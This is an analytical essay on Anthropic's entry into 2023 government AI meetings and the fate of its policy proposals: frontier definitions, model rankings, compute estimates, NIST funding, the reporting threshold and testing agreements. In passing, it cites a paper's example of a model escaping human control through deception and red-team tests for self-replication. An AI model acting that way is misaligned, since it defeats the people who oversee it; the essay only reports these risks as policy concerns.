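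The objection about trust is stronger for the 2023 version of the policy than for its 2024 replacement. AI companies were already competing intensely when Amodei spoke at Bletchley, and the policy he presented there specifically addressed the temptation to copy less careful rivals. Anthropic later decided that the disadvantages of resisting that temptation alone were too great. Its reasoning may be right, but the original promise was supposed to hold under that kind of pressure.

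Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a significant lead over its competitors and can't show that the risk of catastrophe is under control. The other is when all its competitors with similar models have strong safety measures and Anthropic hasn't matched them. In other cases it would "strongly consider pausing", but doesn't commit to it.

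## Why was so small a company counted as a frontier developer?

Anthropic probably got into the 2023 meetings mainly because Claude was one of the best chatbots. In early May, volunteers compared 13 chatbots without knowing their names and rated only OpenAI's GPT-4 higher than Claude. Jack Clark's earlier policy work and the company's reputation for caution may have helped it stand out from other startups, and personal connections may also have helped.

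All of these explanations are inferences. The one reason an official gave for the May guest list, leadership in consumer products, fits Anthropic badly.

### Three definitions of "frontier"

Three definitions of frontier AI came out in the months after the May meeting, from researchers, from companies and from the UK government.

In July 2023, the research paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al.) defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous abilities included helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and escaping human control through deception.

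By this standard, neither Claude nor GPT-4 was a frontier model. The 24 authors thought that no model then in use appeared to have such abilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. One simple test they considered was to cover any foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4 and 26 times the estimate for Claude 2. Some of them wanted a definition based on whether a developer was trying to create new and broad abilities, because a regulator could apply it without first judging how dangerous a model was. All 24 acknowledged that the paper's definition was too imprecise for a law.

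The four companies from the May meeting gave their own definition when they founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July. Their announcement defined frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can do a wide variety of tasks (Anthropic, 2023).

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, issued in autumn 2023 for the Bletchley Park meeting, describes frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

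| Definition | What makes a model "frontier" | Did Claude 2 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | It could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely | Probably not |
| Frontier Model Forum | It exceeds the most advanced existing models | No, because GPT-4 was already out |
| UK government | It matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day | Probably, if those included more than GPT-4 |

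Without the words "match or", the Forum's definition excluded every existing model, including the founders' own products. Yet the Forum required its members to "develop and deploy" frontier models, so the founders must have had a looser meaning in mind, closer to the UK's.

### Did the companies write the definition?

AI companies helped shape the UK government's definition of frontier AI. The government wrote that its definition built on others used by "various civil society and corporate actors". It didn't name them, but its wording is very close to the Frontier Model Forum's. Both refer to models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks", and both compare them with the most advanced models available.

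Companies also had a large part in the researchers' paper. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, and a ninth worked on it as an OpenAI contractor. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to the paper, authors didn't necessarily endorse every claim, and their employers didn't necessarily endorse any.

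Anthropic was the only one of the Forum's four founders without an author on the paper. Anderljung and colleagues do thank Clark and a "Mike Selitto", presumably Anthropic's Michael Sellitto, for feedback, but they don't say what that feedback was.

Helping to define the frontier was not enough to get a company counted as part of it. Sara Hooker, who worked at Cohere's research laboratory, was an author of the paper, so Cohere had a more formal part in it than Anthropic did. But Cohere was not at the White House in May or among the Forum's founders.

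The order of events also suggests that Anthropic did not decide its own status as a frontier developer. The White House invited the company in May, before the three definitions appeared, so they can't explain that first invitation, though they may have made Anthropic's position more secure. Officials had chosen Anthropic without any published test, but by autumn it could point to a definition it had helped write and a trade body it had helped found.

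The Forum's membership rules raise the same concern. New members had to build frontier models, show a "strong commitment to frontier model safety" and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The rules set no minimum for computing power or test scores, and the four founders planned to write the charter and set up the executive board themselves. They promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and said they would consult governments and civil society on the Forum's design.

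One of the Forum's four aims was to support uses of AI against climate change, cancer and cyber threats, the same examples given in the voluntary commitments that the White House had published five days earlier. Companies and officials were evidently working from similar texts that month, but the match doesn't show who copied whom.

Confino (2023) covered the Forum's launch for Fortune and raised the possibility that the industry would in effect help to write lax rules. One interviewee thought policymakers, not the companies, were responsible for preventing undue influence. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft referred Fortune to their announcement, and Anthropic didn't respond.

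Anderljung and colleagues had listed this danger among the weaknesses of their proposal. Regulators need expertise in frontier AI that private companies often hold, so the rules may favor industry. They recommended designing institutions that could resist private interests and getting detailed advice from academics and civil society before putting any of the paper's proposals into practice.

### How good was Claude?

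Outside researchers had evidence of Anthropic's ability well before the May meeting. In November 2022, *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022) presented a Stanford project that tested 30 language models from 12 developers on the same tasks. Anthropic gave the team access to its unreleased model, which had about 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was competitive with a Microsoft and Nvidia model ten times its size.

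The Stanford team attributed this to instruction tuning, which means training a model further with human feedback, and credited OpenAI and Anthropic with pioneering it. Meta's OPT, which had 175 billion parameters, did worse than the best closed models, including Anthropic's. The team had no access to Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Chinchilla, so the results don't show how Anthropic compared with Google's best models.

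More direct comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMSYS, a university research group. Visitors asked two unnamed chatbots the same question and voted for the better answer. LMSYS turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Claude first appeared in the rankings in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), which covered 24 April to 8 May, a period that included the White House meeting.

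GPT-4 came first with 1274 points, and Claude was second with 1224. A 50-point gap means the higher-rated model should win about 57% of the time. In votes between the two, excluding ties, Claude won 32 of 66. That sample is too small to call them equal, but GPT-4 won 79% of its matches against GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model, so Claude was much closer to GPT-4 than GPT-3.5 was.

Google's PaLM 2 joined the Arena later in May, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023). By 19 June the Arena had about 42,000 votes, up from 13,000, and Claude's gap with GPT-4 was still 49 points. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added results from two other tests:

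| Model | Arena rating, 8 May | Arena rating, 19 June | MT-bench (out of 10) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 1274 | 1227 | 8.99 | 86.4 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1224 | 1178 | 7.90 | 75.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1155 | 1130 | 7.94 | 70.0 |
| Vicuna-13B (LMSYS, built on Meta's LLaMA) | 1083 | 1061 | 6.39 | 52.1 |
| PaLM 2, chat version (Google) | Not included | 1038 | 6.40 | No score |
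| LLaMA-13B (Meta) | 826 | 826 | 2.61 | 47.0 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, and MT-bench is a set of 80 two-part conversations. Claude was well behind GPT-4 on both, and on MT-bench it was no better than GPT-3.5. Claude's average MT-bench score fell from 8.15 on the first questions to 7.65 on the follow-up questions, while GPT-4's rose slightly.

GPT-4 scored the MT-bench answers. LMSYS warned that a model judging answers may be biased towards its own, though it also found that GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human judges more than 80% of the time. The Arena had a different weakness, because visitors asked whatever they liked and many of their questions were easy.

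The table gives only a rough comparison with Google and Meta. Google had made PaLM 2 in several sizes, and the one in the table was the version it sold to cloud customers. LLaMA-13B was a small research model that Meta hadn't trained to chat. Vicuna better shows what people could do with Meta's technology, and it was still more than 100 points behind Claude. Llama 2 came out in July, too late for these rankings.

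Officials couldn't have used the first Arena ranking to choose the May guests, because LMSYS published it six days after the meeting. They may have known the Stanford results, tried Claude themselves or relied on what experts told them. The ranking does show that, if they were looking for the companies with the strongest models, Anthropic was a good choice and it was reasonable to leave out Meta.

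Claude 2, released in July, was a modest improvement on Anthropic's previous model. Anthropic reported that it scored 88.0% on a test of school-level maths problems, up from 85.2%. GPT-4 led the Arena until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*. Anthropic was therefore close to the frontier throughout 2023, but behind OpenAI.

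### Computing power and experience

Anthropic looks less impressive by the amount of computing that went into its models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how many operations developers used to train theirs. These figures, in trillions of trillions of operations, come mainly from its database *Compute-intensive models*:

| Model | Developer | Released in 2023 | Training compute | Basis |
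|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March | 21 | Rough estimate; likely range 8 to 44 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection | November | 10 | Company's own figure |
| PaLM 2 | Google | May | 7.3 | Estimate, partly from leaked documents |
| Titan | Amazon | September | 4.8 | Estimate, partly from an engineer's talk |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July | 3.9 | Speculative estimate |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | September | 3.8 | Developer's published figures |

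Claude 2 may have used less than a fifth of GPT-4's computing power, and about as much as a model from a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates. The estimates for both American models are uncertain, so the true ratio could be quite different. But if governments had ranked developers by computing power alone, Anthropic would have had a weaker claim to be a frontier developer than Google or Amazon.

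Inflection later said that Inflection-1, the model behind its chatbot Pi, was trained with about 4% of the computing power used for GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is about a fifth of what Claude 2 used. This helps to explain why officials would have thought of Anthropic before Inflection in May. In November, three weeks after the Bletchley summit, Inflection introduced a model trained with more than twice the computing power of Claude 2, and called it the second most capable language model in the world.

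Anthropic's model had competed with a much larger one in the Stanford tests, which showed that computing power isn't a measure of quality. The founders' experience also mattered. Dario Amodei had led the teams behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his co-founders had worked on the scaling laws, so a government had good reason to ask them where the technology was going.

The founders were not the only people with this experience, though. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, and the Chinese company Huawei described the first public replication eleven months later. Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel followed. Clark (2022) gave this history in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* to warn senators about competition from abroad. Other teams could evidently learn to build such a model without the people who had built the first one. The founders' past may have gotten them a hearing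 at first, but they needed a good model of their own to continue being heard.

### Jack Clark in Washington

Clark gave that testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic was then about a year and a half old and was not yet selling a product.

The title page of the testimony also lists Clark as co-chair of the AI Index, a yearly Stanford report that collects data on AI research, investment and policy, and as a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that advises the president. Anthropic therefore had a formal connection with the executive branch before the chatbot boom began.

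Clark made three main requests. He wanted Congress to fully fund the CHIPS and Science Act, which supports chip manufacturing and research. He also wanted a public computing resource that would let academics run large experiments, and better ways to test AI systems, with a bigger role for NIST. He cited NIST's facial recognition tests as a model. After outside researchers found harmful biases in commercial systems, the agency changed its tests to measure how well the systems worked for different groups of people.

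He also gave senators data, some of it from the AI Index, such as the fact that China had filed 51% of the world's AI patents in 2021. He thought China and the United States were at roughly the same stage of AI development. Clark disclosed in a footnote at the end that an Anthropic model had written the conclusion, apart from a few changes he had made. This gave senators an example of the company's technology months before the public could use it.

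People in Washington could have begun to see Anthropic as a source of advice as early as Clark's testimony. He was already using the word "frontier" for the most expensive models, which only a few organisations, mostly private companies, could afford to build. He predicted that industry would probably "continue to define the frontier", meaning that companies would build the leading models, because it was investing so much in training. By the following summer, companies were also helping to decide what the word "frontier" meant.

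There is no direct evidence that Anthropic's policy work led to the White House invitation. Senate committees don't decide whom the White House invites, and the invitation went to Amodei, not Clark. Meta had a much bigger lobbying operation than Anthropic but was not included in the May meeting. Policy work could make officials aware of a small company they might have overlooked, but it couldn't make up for a weaker model.

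Familiarity with Anthropic probably mattered more in the Senate than at the White House. Clark had testified about AI a year before he attended the first Insight Forum, and he had offered senators the kind of briefing that the forums were meant to provide. That familiarity may explain why Anthropic was at a forum and Inflection was at none, even though Inflection had a chatbot and, by the end of the year, a very large model.

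### The careful company

Anthropic's reputation also suited what the hosts wanted to discuss. The White House invited the chief executives to talk about risks. The UK summit concentrated on people misusing AI, for example for biological or cyber attacks, and on humans losing control of advanced systems. The UK Government left bias, misinformation and mass automation mainly to other international bodies and to national policy. Amodei had warned the Senate about both misuse and loss of control in July, so his company's interests closely matched the summit's agenda.

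In 2024, Axios described Anthropic as the "slower-paced and more measured" competitor to OpenAI. The company encouraged this view. When Claude 2 came out, Daniela Amodei told Fast Company Middle East that the model was harder than earlier ones to push into offensive or dangerous answers, but added that "no language model in the world is perfectly safe".

Officials worried about risk have reason to invite a company that agrees with them. They can point to it as support, and its presence makes it harder for the other executives to claim that safety is incompatible with business.

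Still, caution can't have been the main requirement. OpenAI and Microsoft were both invited, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public and Microsoft had rushed to put a chatbot into its search engine. MIRI had been warning about advanced AI for much longer than Anthropic, and it wasn't at the May meeting. The press descriptions of Anthropic as the careful company also date from July 2023 or later, when government attention may already have contributed to that reputation.

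Safety more plausibly explains why officials would choose Anthropic over similar startups. They may have wanted one or two small companies alongside Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic had a strong model and was willing to discuss catastrophic risks. Inflection presented Pi as a friendly personal assistant, and Cohere sold language models to businesses.

### Personal ties

Some people have suspected that Anthropic owed its place to connections among donors, researchers and policy advisers, and such connections did exist. *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks Clark, among others, along with Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The paper also thanks Tom Kalil, a former senior official in the White House science office, which sent out the May invitations.

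These names show that people close to Anthropic belonged to the same policy circle as some of those designing regulation, but not that any of them recommended the company to the White House. The list records only that 35 people, including researchers from several think tanks, gave feedback on a paper. Kalil no longer worked for the government.

Google's financial support is a second possible explanation. The Associated Press described the May guests as Google, Microsoft and two startups they supported, which could suggest that Anthropic came as Google's partner. But the article didn't claim this, and Google didn't need a second representative. Amodei told senators in July that Google had no seats on Anthropic's board.

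The explanation is also hard to test, because people who worry about advanced AI tend to know each other, fund each other and read the same papers. If officials asked experts in that field which companies had the best models, the experts would have named Anthropic whether or not they had friends there. One would need a record of who advised the White House on the guest list to tell whether personal ties mattered. The best-documented tie between Anthropic and the administration is a public one, Clark's seat on the advisory committee.

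### Did Anthropic have to build models to be heard?

Amodei and Kaplan told the Senate that building frontier models let Anthropic study dangers that might not appear in smaller models, develop defences and warn others. On this view, a safety organisation without a model would have less to tell a government and less reason to expect an invitation.

Clark's comments to Axios in 2024 support part of this. He wanted Anthropic to be an "honest broker" that generated information and passed it on, and he was uneasy about how much more the company knew about the technology than lawmakers did. Anthropic had privately briefed officials on the biology study, which was this kind of information.

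But people did not need to have built a frontier model to give advice in public or to senators. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified beside Amodei at the July hearing, and MIRI's Malo Bourgon spoke at the same Insight Forum as Kaplan. Trade unions, universities and civil rights groups took part in other forums, and dozens of academic and civil society bodies were on the guest list for Bletchley.

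Having its own model was much more useful to Anthropic in meetings where governments wanted companies to do something. The May meeting at the White House had no guests from outside the industry, and the July commitments were promises about the companies' own models. At Bletchley, the official list for the session on testing named only governments and companies. Only Anthropic could hand over Claude for testing before release, which gave it a place in some discussions that expertise alone would not have earned.

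British officials seem to have made a similar distinction. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* reports that the prime minister met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and calls their companies the "three largest AI labs". Anthropic was not large by staff or revenue, so the phrase makes sense only as a description of companies that trained leading models. Washington's choice of guests that month may also have influenced the UK.

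The research argument for building models is harder to judge. Bommasani and colleagues ran more than 4,900 evaluations on other developers' models, including Anthropic's. They spent $38,000 on access to the commercial models and used almost 20,000 hours of processor time on the open ones. Anthropic had raised about a billion dollars by the following spring. Outsiders could therefore produce useful evidence for a tiny fraction of what it cost to be a frontier developer. Kaplan would reply that some safety research needs more than outside access.

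Outsiders also needed developers' permission to study private models. Anthropic gave the Stanford team access to its unreleased model, but the team couldn't get access to PaLM or Chinchilla. In 2022, Clark had proposed the public computing resource for academics as a partial solution. It would have let universities run experiments near the frontier and check the safety of the latest systems, which he thought would make the private sector more accountable. It would also have given governments more people to consult who understood advanced models and didn't sell them.

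## What did Anthropic gain, and which of its proposals became policy?

Anthropic's best-documented gain was working access to government testers. In August 2024 it agreed to give the US AI safety institute early access to its models, and OpenAI signed a similar agreement. Several official policies resembled Anthropic's 2023 requests, and one used the same number. But Anthropic wasn't alone in making such requests, and the official texts don't credit it. The company also became better known, but no direct evidence connects the 2023 meetings with any contract or investment.

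### The requests

Anthropic published most of its requests, so they are easy to date:

| Date (2023) | Anthropic's proposal | Closest official action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | A $15 million increase for NIST's AI work, and a voluntary testbed for language models | Up to $10 million for the US AI safety institute, March 2024 |
| June | Confidential registration of training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, before they begin | Reporting rule in Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
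| June | Compulsory red-teaming by outsiders before release | The order made companies report red-team results but didn't require outside testers |
| June | Guidance on how companies could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law | None in the order's section on safety |
| July | Secure development standards for AI models, applied through government contracts | NIST guidance, under the order |
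| 25 July | Tests for new models, with release only for those that passed | No federal law by January 2025 |
| November | Company policies like the RSP, as a prototype for regulation | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |

The June proposals come from Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), a reply to questions from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic said in a post from the same week, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, that the reply contained some of its "core AI policy proposals". Anthropic's comment was one of about 1,447 that NTIA received, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023).

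Anthropic also claimed a part in the voluntary commitments, writing in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), five days after the White House announced them, that it had been pleased to "advocate for and join in" them. This is the company's own account, and six other companies made the same commitments on the day of the announcement.

A policy can resemble an earlier request without having come from it. Four questions help to separate the stronger cases from the weaker ones:

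| | Reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 | US AI safety institute | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic ask before the decision? | Yes | Partly; it asked for money and a testbed at NIST, but not for an institute | Yes |
| Did others ask too? | Yes, including OpenAI | Yes, for more government testing | Yes, including the Alignment Research Center |
| Does the text follow Anthropic's wording? | Same number, mostly different duties | Very little | Similar structure, different terms |
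| Do officials credit it? | No | Only as one of several companies | No |

### The reporting threshold

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register on 1 November 2023, set out the order's main duty for AI companies. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intention to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are roughly general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

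Companies had to tell the government about any current or planned training and how they protected it from attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they guarded them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days.

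In its June comment, Anthropic had proposed that developers register large training runs with their own government before starting them. It said the exact cutoff needed more research, but suggested that "a plausible bar for now would be 10^26 FLOP or higher" (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training compute). The registration could include the model's size, its expected completion date, a safety plan, procedures for halting the run and names of the responsible staff.

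The number is the same, and in both cases it was meant to be temporary. The lists of information are less alike. Anthropic's list for the registry includes completion dates, halting procedures and staff names, which Section 4.2 doesn't require, but it leaves out red-team results. Until NIST wrote testing guidance, the order required results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. All four topics were already in the July voluntary commitments, so the drafters probably worked from that document or something close to it.

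The shared number is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 10<sup>26</sup> is the next power of ten above Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Anyone who wanted a round number that would exempt existing models and cover the next generation would be likely to choose it. Anderljung and colleagues, who used the same example in July, expected any such cutoff to cover some harmless models. They suggested lowering the cutoff over time as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

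Anthropic itself had doubts about the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, the part of its proposal that the US government adopted. Elsewhere in the June comment, it argued that regulators should look at what a model could do, because thresholds based on size or computing power "change rapidly as the state-of-the-art shifts". It trusted the threshold less than the rest of its proposal and offered it only as a stopgap until better tests existed.

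OpenAI had asked for something stronger. In written testimony for a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain capability threshold (quoted in *AI labs statements on governance*, a collection of company statements on the Effective Altruism Forum). At the hearing, he proposed a new agency that could take away a developer's licence. OpenAI repeated its support for registration and licensing in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted on 12 June, within about a week of Anthropic's comment.

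Think tanks made related proposals. In July, CNAS (2023) recommended tracking the data centres that could train frontier models and checking the identity of customers who used large amounts of computing power. The order included a similar plan, under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models.

The best lead on who drafted the section is a September 2024 letter from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, to Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. RAND's spokesperson had said that it gave only initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order, which Biden signed in October 2023, included all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott,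 had made to Congress the month before.

Cruz was attacking the order, and much of his letter is about online censorship. But he had no reason to play down Anthropic's part, and he mentions the company only for its ties to RAND.

Trump scrapped the reporting rule along with the rest of the order, and the order he signed in June 2026 took a voluntary approach. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The text in the Federal Register lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

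### A closer match

A less noticed clause of Biden's order follows Anthropic's wording more closely. NIST already had a Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of practices for writing software that is hard to attack. In July 2023, in *Frontier model security*, Anthropic encouraged "extending SSDF to encompass model development". Three months later, section 4.1 of the order gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the framework, covering generative AI and dual-use foundation models.

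Even here, officials could have had the idea without Anthropic, since NIST had written the framework and adding AI to it was an obvious next step. Section 4.1 of the order also produced only guidance, leaving out the most forceful part of Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic wanted the government to buy only from companies that followed the framework and had two-party control, which means that no employee can alter or copy something as sensitive as a model's weights without a second person's approval. It expected purchasing rules to have nearly the effect of a general regulation, because many frontier developers rented computers from cloud companies that sold to the government.

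### The $15 million request

Anthropic's request for NIST funding is the easiest of its proposals to trace because it specified an amount. In April 2023 the company sent a memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*, to the congressional subcommittees that set the agency's budget. It recommended $15 million and 22 staff positions more for AI than NIST had in fiscal year 2023, which would have doubled the agency's AI staff.

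NIST's own request for 2024 already included $5 million more for AI and an estimated 11 positions, so Anthropic was proposing another $10 million and about 11 more positions. The $15 million total was less than the $25 million NIST had requested for 2021. By Anthropic's count, Congress had last met one of the agency's AI requests in full in the 2020 budget. The company warned that these figures were approximate because NIST sometimes combined AI with other programs.

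The extra staff would have catalogued existing tests, checked whether they measured what they were meant to, and written standards for what companies should disclose. They could also have built a testbed where developers could have language models checked before release. This would have followed the example of NIST's testing of facial recognition systems, which Clark had praised to the Senate the year before. *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), the Anthropic post that accompanied the memo, called the idea "shovel ready" compared with proposals for new agencies or a pause in AI development.

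Clark told VentureBeat that it was "a little weird" for a company like Anthropic to lobby for this. He argued that if NIST lacked money, the companies would do most of the measuring of AI systems, because they were the ones spending on it.

Congress settled the 2024 budget in March 2024, almost a year later. NIST requested $1.63 billion and got $1.46 billion in total, according to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024). FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* puts the cut from the previous year at nearly 12%, while Axios' rounded figures give about 9%.

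AI research at NIST comes out of an account for scientific and technical work. These are the main figures for it:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Increase for AI that Anthropic asked for | $15 million |
| Part of this that NIST had already requested | $5 million |
| Program funding in the account, fiscal year 2023 | $890 million |
| Program funding in the account, fiscal year 2024 | $857 million |
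| Change | −$33 million |
| Most that NIST could spend on the AI safety institute | $10 million |
| Earmarks in the same account | $223 million |

The account grew if earmarks are included. Earmarks are sums that members of Congress set aside for particular projects, often in their own states or districts. These earmarks came to about 15 times what Anthropic had requested for AI, so Congress could find money for NIST's budget when members wanted to fund a specific project.

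The $10 million for the institute came closest to a success, but it wasn't additional money. A Democratic staffer on the House Science Committee told FedScoop that NIST might have to cut other research to pay for it. Neither article gives NIST's total AI spending that year, so it may have risen a little or fallen, but Congress didn't approve the increase Anthropic had proposed.

Senators made the more direct request for the $10 million. Akin Gump's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports that Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young wrote to the budget negotiators about it in January 2024. Giant FM's *Senator Young and colleagues lead effort* lists Maria Cantwell instead of Schumer among the senators who made the request.

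Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young had hosted the AI Insight Forums, where they heard from Clark and Kaplan in person. Anthropic may have helped persuade them, but so may Ng and Bourgon, who had also wanted more money for NIST. By then the institute was also an administration project that needed funding anyway.

Almeida (2026), in *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research*, reports that the bill for the 2026 fiscal year gave NIST $55 million for AI, including $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the institute's name since June 2025. If that is right, the institute's budget was the same as two years earlier, although the models it was supposed to test had improved enormously.

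### The institute

Anthropic wanted NIST to do more but had not asked for an AI safety institute. The Biden administration chose to create one inside NIST. Britain was setting up its own institute at the same time, and that institute is at least as likely as Anthropic's proposal to have been the model.

The institute's work was still close to what Anthropic had described in April 2023. Section 4.1 of Biden's order required NIST to create benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, guidelines for red-teaming and, with other agencies, testbeds. The institute took on this kind of work, and within a year it was testing Claude before release. In its April memo, Anthropic had imagined a place where developers would voluntarily bring models for such testing.

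In May 2023 Altman proposed a licensing agency, which would have had far more power than the institute. The institute was closer to what Anthropic had suggested, but the government probably chose it more because it was much cheaper and needed no new law.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the best case that Anthropic influenced the content of policy. At a summit that followed the one at Bletchley Park, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as firms from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada.

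Each company agreed to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The policy would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain what the company would do as a model approached one. If the company couldn't keep the risks below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

This is close to the basic structure of the RSP, which Anthropic had published eight months earlier and Amodei had presented to governments at Bletchley. By the Seoul summit, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had broadly similar policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes all three policies as defining capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls on security and release.

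The Alignment Research Center suggested such policies before Anthropic did. The UK government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, had also recommended them in its October 2023 guide. The Seoul commitments don't use the RSP's terms, such as AI Safety Levels, or credit any company. Anthropic most likely contributed a working example. Officials could more easily ask 16 companies for a policy with thresholds once one company had shown what it looked like and had stayed in business.

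The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. On a plain reading, the part about not developing a model is now firmer than Anthropic's own policy, which since 2026 has in most cases committed the company only to "strongly consider pausing".

### Working with the testers

On 29 August 2024, the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Each set up a framework for the institute to get access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. Government and company researchers would work together on ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

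The agreements aren't legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, a statement to a House committee, Clark (2025) said that Anthropic's agreement let the company draw on government expertise in assessing threats and gave policymakers an early look at new technology. Anthropic kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems". The institute therefore had no power to stop the release of a new version of Claude, even if it found a serious problem. In July 2023, Amodei had asked Congress to create that power.

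This access was valuable to Anthropic because government specialists know things about weapons and foreign attackers that a private company can't easily find out, and a company that regularly works with them learns what worries them. But Anthropic had no advantage here over OpenAI, its closest rival. Google and Microsoft had also been at the White House in May 2023, yet NIST's announcement doesn't include them, so an invitation to that meeting evidently didn't lead automatically to a testing agreement.

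The one official link between the agreements and the events of 2023 is NIST's statement that its evaluations would build on Biden's executive order and on the voluntary commitments that "leading AI model developers" had made to the administration. This gives the companies some credit as a group and supports the view that the July 2023 promises, although weak, gave officials a starting point.

Clark told the House committee that CAISI would continue the voluntary agreements under Trump. The agreements outlasted the reporting rule, another part of Biden's policy, perhaps because both the companies and the new administration found them useful and neither had to give up much. Clark also asked Congress to invest in CAISI's ability to test models. Anthropic had made a similar request for NIST two years earlier.

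### Money and reputation

Anthropic reported spending about $280,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, slightly more than OpenAI's $260,000 but far less than large technology companies such as Meta, which spend many millions of dollars a year. Its place at the 2023 meetings was therefore not the result of an expensive lobbying campaign, though the reported totals don't include everything a company does to build relationships with officials. In 2024 Anthropic's spending rose to about $720,000 and OpenAI's to about $1.76 million.

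Being seen with the president may have reassured investors and so helped Anthropic raise money, but there is no direct evidence of this for any of them. The company's $450 million round closed nineteen days after Amodei went to the White House, but a round of that size usually takes longer to arrange, and two weeks before the meeting VentureBeat had described the company as seeking billions of dollars. Amazon's investment in September 2023 came after the July commitments and the Senate hearing, so its timing is more consistent with the meetings having helped. But Amazon also had strong commercial reasons to invest, because its own language models were still new and it sold computing power to AI developers.

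The evidence on government contracts is similar. According to Clark, all 18 US intelligence agencies were using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, by June 2025. It refuses fewer questions about classified material and is better at languages important to intelligence agencies. The agencies adopted it well after the 2023 meetings, and its quality is enough to explain their interest.

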